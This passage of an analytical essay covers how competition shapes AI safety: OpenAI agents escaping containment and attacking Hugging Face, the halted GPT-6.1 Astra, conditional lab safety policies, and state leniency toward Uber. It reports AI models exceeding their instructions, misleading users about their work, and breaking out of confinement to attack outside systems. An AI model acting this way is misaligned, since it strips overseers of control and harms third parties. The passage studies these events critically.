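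In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blames greed and compares the case to the Ford Pinto scandal. The exchange is better evidence than the Pinto memo, which was about a different kind of accident than the lawsuits were. But the exchange doesn't show that a later release would have prevented the attack.

By 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reaching the internet, more than six weeks before the attack on 11 July. A second team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage led to a security alert on 5 July. After the attack, OpenAI needed another week to work out what had happened. It conceded in its own report that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Pressure to meet a release date may make people slow to follow up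 a warning, but so may poor organisation. OpenAI has since arranged for its systems to page researchers and security engineers automatically when a model does something dangerous, a measure that would hardly have delayed a release.

*OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In the Hugging Face case, an unreleased model accounted for 95 percent of the agents. Release dates are therefore also a weaker explanation for these incidents, though a race to build better models could still have hurried their testing.

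Technical mistakes also contributed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that neither OpenAI nor its software supplier had known about the flaw that allowed the models to escape. No comparable exchange about deadlines has emerged from Anthropic, and its open internet connection looks like an error. Four rival companies had similar failures within months. They may all have been hurrying for the same reason, or none of them may have known how to contain such capable agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, blamed the problem partly on OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but added that the others were not much better.

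The investigation that followed was also short. OpenAI brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. According to Jackson and Ford, the researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long records and over a million messages, and relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read them. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May, and did not let them use the unreleased model. It published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside their findings on 26 August and launched GPT-6 Astra the following month.

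### Delayed and restricted releases

Developers have also held models back. On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond what it was asked to do and misled users about its work. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within instructions and persisting when a task gets difficult. Customers want both, so correcting the fault could have made the model less useful to them.

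The decision is good evidence that tests can stop a release even when competition is intense. But it came after weeks of damaging news about OpenAI's agents, when another incident would have been especially harmful to the company. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

OpenAI had moved more gradually in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November, starting with the smallest version. It gave up little revenue by waiting, since it was not yet selling its models. Anthropic had more revenue to lose by limiting access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, because it had paying customers who wanted its best models. It offered Mythos through a programme called Glasswing to selected organisations that could use it to find flaws in their own software. In June 2026 it added about 150 more, including power, water and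 healthcare organisations, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026).

Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without similar safeguards. A restricted release therefore gives defenders a head start only until a competitor catches up. Anthropic has also kept competing, launching Claude Opus 5.5 soon after GPT-6 Astra appeared, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down.

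A developer that releases an open-weight model too early has fewer ways to limit the damage. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and others can remove its trained refusals. Tom's Hardware describes how such altered versions circulate online. Safety work postponed until after release does not change the copies already downloaded.

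## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework lets a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before it is under pressure to meet a release date. The strictest promise a developer can make is to stop until the safeguards are ready. A developer that stops loses little if every competitor stops too, but a great deal if none does, so developers have made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival is careless. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

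### How one company's promise depends on another's

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, will each finish a dangerous model in January and need until May to make it safe. If A promises to wait regardless of what B does, B can sell an unsafe model for four months without competition. A could instead promise to wait only if it has good evidence that B will wait, and B could make the same promise about A. These promises allow both companies to wait until May but don't ensure it, because both can also release in January without breaking their word if neither has good evidence that the other will wait.

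Another kind of condition lets a company weaken its safeguards if its rival's are weaker, as long as it stays slightly ahead. Suppose companies A and B each rate their own safeguards at 90 out of 100, but each rates its rival's 10 points lower than the rival does. A rates B at 80, so it lowers its own safeguards to 81. B then rates A at 71 and drops to 72, which A rates at 62, so A drops to 63. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one. If they agreed on the scores, the decline would never start, so the condition works only if the companies can judge each other's safeguards accurately.

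### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates it. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and this commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

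Anthropic could still change the policy itself. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That revision did not mention rivals, so a developer can loosen its rules without relying on a clause about what competitors do.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most clearly for a model that could help expert teams create biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of such a model. Its industry-wide recommendation is that developers show that even well-resourced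 attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or get around its safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the unconditional promise is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it acted before competition forced it to choose between keeping the promise and staying competitive.

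An appendix sets out three promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The last row of this table follows from the other three but is not in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
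| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

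The case in the last row may be the most common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The promise about safe competitors requires all of them to be safe. If there were five, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be about 33 percent. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also has the least room for caution when the race is close.

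Version 3.0 requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and admit when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose a similar danger, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the trust that helps control the company must approve the report, not just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly, but they don't require it to stop.

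In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the website Tech Trenches repeats its June 2026 objection to an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. It called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection applies equally to the second row of the table but less to the first, because if Anthropic clearly pulled ahead, it would have to delay an unsafe model even though its competitors had promised nothing. The appendix on competitors was still part of the policy after a revision in July 2026.

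### The clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction, by letting the company relax its requirements. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

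If another developer releases or develops a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

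The last condition addresses the problem in the example of A and B, because OpenAI cannot easily rely on a flattering view of its own safeguards if it has to show its evidence. But the framework does not name an outsider who must agree with the comparison, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once a careless rival has made the world more dangerous, each further relaxation may add little risk, even if several developers' relaxations together add a lot.

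A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when this clause isn't used. An internal advisory group considers the risk already created by other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has to announce any change it makes to its requirements under the clause, but the framework sets no similar condition for the group's judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

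OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accept different risks. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a rival has been careless, and it must remain more careful than that rival. A single open-weight model could meet the first condition permanently, because its developer could not withdraw it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without waiting for a rival to be careless, and it has no rule about remaining more careful than the least careful developer. But it says it will keep at least its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever others do.

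In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out in 2023. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

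OpenAI had meanwhile paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It acted after its models attacked Hugging Face and after seeing early evidence about Astra's abilities. The pause is evidence that a developer can sometimes pause training on its own, although OpenAI had just suffered a serious security failure and launched Astra the following month.

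Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in September 2025, its staff wrote that the security recommendations would be effective only if the whole industry adopted them, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. This describes a limit on what Google's safeguards can achieve, whereas OpenAI's clause explicitly permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. Google also said it would inform governments when a model posed a material risk to public safety that its safeguards had not dealt with.

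Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges it an improvement, partly because it requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the paper says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. A developer that judges its own models can respond to competition even if its framework never mentions competitors.

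### Whether a careful company should stop alone

The argument for conditional promises is most convincing when people can switch between models. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to plan an attack, and a company's safeguards would stop 95 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, all 100 can use that instead, and the careful company's restraint prevents almost nothing. If the company paused anyway, it would lose customers, researchers and influence over future rules.

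That reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. If two companies each train a model with an independent 10 percent chance of escaping and causing serious damage, the chance of at least one such accident is 19 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 10 percent, even if the other changes nothing. Other developers' accidents did not make the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face any less harmful. A company that treats its own contribution to the risk as small because others are dangerous too may be wrong about loss of control, even if it is right about misuse.

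Even for accidents, stopping could backfire if the careless rival used the time to gain a lead and then took greater risks. A rival that neglected safety only because it feared losing might slow down once the pressure eased, but one that wanted to dominate the market might speed up.

A conditional commitment also lets the company that would lose money by waiting decide whether its rivals are careless, often without seeing how those rivals train or test their models. As with A and B, a wrong judgement can lead both sides to lower their safeguards. An unconditional promise avoids this because nobody needs to know what competitors are doing.

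Unconditional steps can also spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the employers they rejected which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers then "almost without fail" take more interest in it. This is his own account, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much safety influenced them. Thezvi also argues that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards more powerful AI, which may do more harm than the copied practices do good.

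Companies are probably most likely to copy a rival's safety practices when the practices are easy to adopt and visible to outsiders. A competitor may match a new kind of safety report to avoid looking careless, but it has less reason to match a six-month delay, because it would gain customers by continuing. The case for making a promise conditional on what rivals do is therefore much stronger for long pauses than for outside inspection, honest reporting or basic security.

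### The appeals of September 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the initial training of new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had joined from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a series of posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

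Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but raced to be first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the posts in Turkish). He told the Wall Street Journal that compromises on safety were inevitable while companies competed with one another and with Chinese developers. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but believed that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

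Coxon's account is useful evidence about motives, because he had worked at both companies and his description of Anthropic matches the reasoning in version 3.0. But in the published posts, he did not name any test or safeguard that either company had dropped to save time. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

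Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

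Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
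2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Using outside evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. That step takes some time and means giving up some secrecy, but it does not require the company to slow down. The steps that would slow development depended on what competitors and governments did, which was consistent with version 3.0. Outside evaluators could still make those later steps easier by showing each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

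Other industry leaders responded within days. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, but that the details needed work. Altman's promise is this episode's best example of one developer's voluntary step leading another to match it.

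None of them promised to slow down alone. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model protects people from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

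Some sceptics thought the essay served Anthropic's commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial races make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, whatever the leader's motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reported that some people called the essay a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others called it far too timid. He preferred to take Amodei's worries at face value, and noted that President Trump had rejected a slowdown.

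The commercial explanation is hard to test. Anthropic had a financial reason to look responsible before selling shares, but it also had a financial reason not to tell investors that its main product was dangerous and that it wanted to develop it more slowly. Amodei had been warning about the risks for years. A better test is whether the company afterwards did anything that slowed its work or cost it money.

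### What followed by December

The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In September Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main conclusions without the company editing them (24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик*). A company can allow this and still withhold the evidence, but readers then have to take the conclusions on trust.

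The same difficulty arose more widely. In December thezvi wrote that developers were giving evaluators access but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. This makes evaluators less useful for conditional promises, because a competitor would want to know that the evaluators had seen enough to notice cheating.

METR's findings suggest that development had been speeding up. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Around 80 percent of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate compares most of 2026 with the year before, so it can't show whether the September appeals had any effect. It also covers only one company and one kind of task, and METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

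Companies kept releasing new models after the essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after the wide release of its predecessor. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes a Google executive who said the model "illustrates the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward". Google first gave access to selected cybersecurity experts, so it was more cautious about releasing the model than about developing it.

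Companies had started work on these models before September, so their release dates don't prove that nobody slowed down. Anthropic's decision to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is more relevant. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

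Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in such a close race. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and ran at twice the previous year's rate for the rest of the year, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it had the year before. Other work actually continued during the delay.

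Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or the new one. It accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not show that investors reward caution, because they could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

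The delay counts against the idea that a developer can slow down only if its rivals do. Anthropic postponed a training run in a close race, although no one had promised to do the same. Version 3.0 did not require the delay, and Anthropic said that no security incident had forced it. But that Anthropic could manage a delay of this length is weak evidence of whether it would accept one of six months.

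Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company decides which research counts as safety work, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei did not say that anyone would check. Many techniques improve both safety and capability, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and more useful.

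On the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. It asked every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. It did not say at what level of capability it would stop, or who would decide that control was at risk.

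## Governments that relax safety rules to compete

In September 2026, chief executives of AI developers asked governments to help the industry slow down, but governments have their own competitive reasons to refuse. A state may want a company's jobs, a country may fear falling behind a rival, and an army may want to use a model in ways its developer forbids. Arizona's welcome for Uber is the best documented example of a government competing for a firm.

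### How Uber came to test in Arizona

Uber put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco in December 2016 without the permit that California required. It argued that the rules did not apply because a person had to monitor the cars constantly. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Lincoln Daily News) quotes the legal definition Uber relied on, which covered cars able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber's interpretation would have exempted almost any test car with a safety driver. Yet 20 other companies were testing in California under the same permit, according to *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016).

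After a week of talks, California said it would revoke the registrations of Uber's 16 cars and invited the company to apply for a permit. Uber declined and sent the cars to Arizona on 22 December. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been advertising his state to the company on social media. "California may not want you, but we do," he said in a statement, describing the move as economic development.

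The Drive's *Did a Twitter Campaign Draw Uber’s Self-Driving Cars to Arizona* describes California's permit application as neither complicated nor lengthy, although it required $5 million in insurance. Uber may have objected more to the reporting rules that came with the permit. California required permit holders to report crashes and to disclose each year how often their systems disengaged, and in early 2017 Uber's cars needed human help about every 0.8 miles. But no public document shows that Uber left California to avoid these reports, and it obtained a California permit in March 2017.

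### What Arizona left out

Ducey's executive order of August 2015 allowed companies to test self-driving cars with or without a person inside. According to the NTSB, the order's only requirement for the automated driving itself was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the car's movement if necessary. The order did not tell the state's transport department to ask companies for applications.

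A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, were registered and insured, and could stop safely if the system failed. The department had no process for checking these statements. For cars with a person inside, the order required companies only to follow existing laws and regulations. Uber always had someone at the wheel, so it never submitted anything to the state. Arizona had in effect treated a safety driver as sufficient protection, but Uber's driver in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone.

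The NTSB compared three states' rules for testing with a safety driver, as they stood in 2019.

| State | Permit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None | The same laws that apply to ordinary cars |
| California | Compulsory | Driver training, earlier tests in controlled conditions, reports on crashes and disengagements |
| Pennsylvania | Voluntary, but all six developers testing there had one | Driver training, measures against fatigue and inattention, and above 25 mph either a second person or enhanced training |

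Uber's move to Arizona does not by itself explain the crash, because California's conditions would not necessarily have prevented it. California did not require a second person in the car, and Uber already trained its drivers and tested on a track. Pennsylvania's conditions came closer, but the state had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published the conditions in July 2018, partly in response to Herzberg's death.

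The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for handling driver inattention, and have experts review it. Had Arizona done this before the crash, Uber would have had to explain how it would keep a lone driver watching the road, and a reviewer could have asked how often supervisors looked at the recordings. Such reviews seem to find gaps, since Pennsylvania asked all six applicants for more information before granting a permit.

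After the crash, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing and set up a research institute for automated vehicles. By November 2019 the state had not changed its testing rules, so other companies could still test as Uber had. The NTSB judged that this inaction and the lack of an approval process in 2018 showed shortcomings in how Arizona protected the public.

Regulation can also create bad incentives. The NTSB cited criticism that California's count of disengagements could tempt a developer to let its software keep driving when it should hand over control. It also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured which states' rules made testing safer.

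### Whether a state has to be lenient

The industry stayed in California despite the state's strict rules. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with a safety driver. Of the companies testing there in December 2016, only Uber left over the permit, and the NTSB later found its safety practices inadequate. A state that competes by not checking companies' safety practices may be especially attractive to companies whose practices are poor.

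Careful companies like light rules too, and Waymo also chose the Phoenix area for its early driverless cars. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers there have about 1.4 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. A permit process that replaced 10 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving would have led to about 14 extra injury crashes. This is the best argument for leniency, because delaying a safe technology also hurts people. But delaying Uber in the same way might have saved Herzberg's life, and a state that does not examine companies before they start cannot tell careful ones like Waymo from ones like Uber.

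### Federal rules for self-driving cars

Federal law would not have stopped Uber either. Automatic emergency braking was not compulsory, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's system. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit voluntary assessments of their own work, but it did not publish any evaluation of them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) urged NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to check whether they included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of safety drivers.

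NHTSA was still planning a performance standard for self-driving cars in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted to define the driving skills such cars need and the tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency intended to begin by asking for comments.

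NHTSA had moved faster on removing old requirements. In 2025 it widened a programme that exempts some self-driving vehicles from safety standards. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless cars, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. In October it proposed dropping requirements for manual lighting controls in such cars (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026).

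Many of these changes probably reduce safety only a little, because a car that no person ever drives does not need mirrors. But removing every manual control could cause trouble in an emergency. Morrison himself complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews, who do not bring extra people to drive them away. The larger concern is that companies may be free of the old requirements years before NHTSA can test whether their software drives safely.

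Congress has considered national rules but not passed them. In February 2026 a House panel voted 12 to 11 for the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require federal safety standards by September 2027. It would also override state laws on self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, but told the hearing she expected the parties to agree eventually.

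In May, another House committee approved a $580 billion highway bill with the first federal framework for self-driving trucks. Manufacturers would have to show in a documented safety case that a truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. The transport department would have two years to write the standard, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Critics quoted by Streetsblog USA in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) said the bill would clear the way for untested vehicles. The full House never voted on it, and the next Congress is likely to take up the negotiations, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead them in the House, has said he does not want to start from scratch.

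A national minimum standard could stop states from competing for companies as Arizona did, because no state could offer weaker rules. But if federal law overrode strict state rules before federal tests existed, the whole country would be as lightly regulated as Arizona was in 2018.

California meanwhile tightened its rules in April 2026. Companies must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case. The state reviews it and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This process is close to what the NTSB had asked of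 Arizona.

The same rules opened California to heavy self-driving trucks and required 500,000 miles at each stage. The Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, sued the state over the rules in August, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). California relaxed a ban and strengthened its checks at the same time, so a government can admit a new industry without reducing its scrutiny.

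### The argument about China

Federal officials often justify lighter rules by pointing to China. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented his framework for self-driving vehicles in April 2025, he said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate", according to David Shepardson of Reuters. Bob Latta, the sponsor of the SELF DRIVE Act, also mentioned competition with China, Fox News reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

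President Trump has taken the same view of AI in general. Mills reports that after the industry's calls for restraint in September 2026, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down. His administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's safety law for frontier developers took effect weeks later.

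The case for worrying about China is serious. Some AI models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. A hostile government that got such a model first could attack hospitals or power grids before defenders had a comparable one. Slowing AI development also delays benefits such as new medicines. Like a company, a country that paused alone might face these risks and delays without making AI any safer.

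How damaging a pause would be depends on how close China is, and the evidence is mixed. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and according to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones. China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

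Chinese developers have kept up despite this shortage partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors.

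The more Chinese AI progress depends on distillation, or copying from American models, the weaker the case against slowing down. Suppose American developers paused with a four-month lead. If their Chinese rivals kept going at full speed, they would catch up in four months. If half of the rivals' progress came from copying newer American models, the pause would halve their speed and they would need eight months. Distillation also limits what the United States can gain by racing, because Chinese developers can learn from each better American model. Preventing the copying might protect the lead more than shortening safety tests would.

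The argument about China, like the companies' case for conditional promises, is much stronger against a six-month pause, which could use up the whole lead, than against inspections or a week of tests. Chinese developers face rules too. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, although much of the assessment concerns political content.

For self-driving cars, the argument is weaker still. A country that came second would lose sales but would not be defenceless. The United States has also barred Chinese automated-driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year, so American and Chinese companies will compete mainly outside the United States. A safety rule that applied only on American roads would not stop an American company from selling cars abroad.

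### The European Union's delay

The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now start in December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a campaign to make European business more competitive. It also proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, so the postponement is not clear evidence that the EU gave up safety to compete. A second delay once the standards exist would be better evidence. The EU did not postpone its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2026.

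### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can press a developer to remove limits on how people use its models. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes how the two sides later clashed over the contract's terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

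In February 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon was concerned that commanders could not be sure Claude would carry out a lawful task when they needed it, though it did not accuse the company of sabotage. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, notes that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a special version for national security work but kept its two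 limits.

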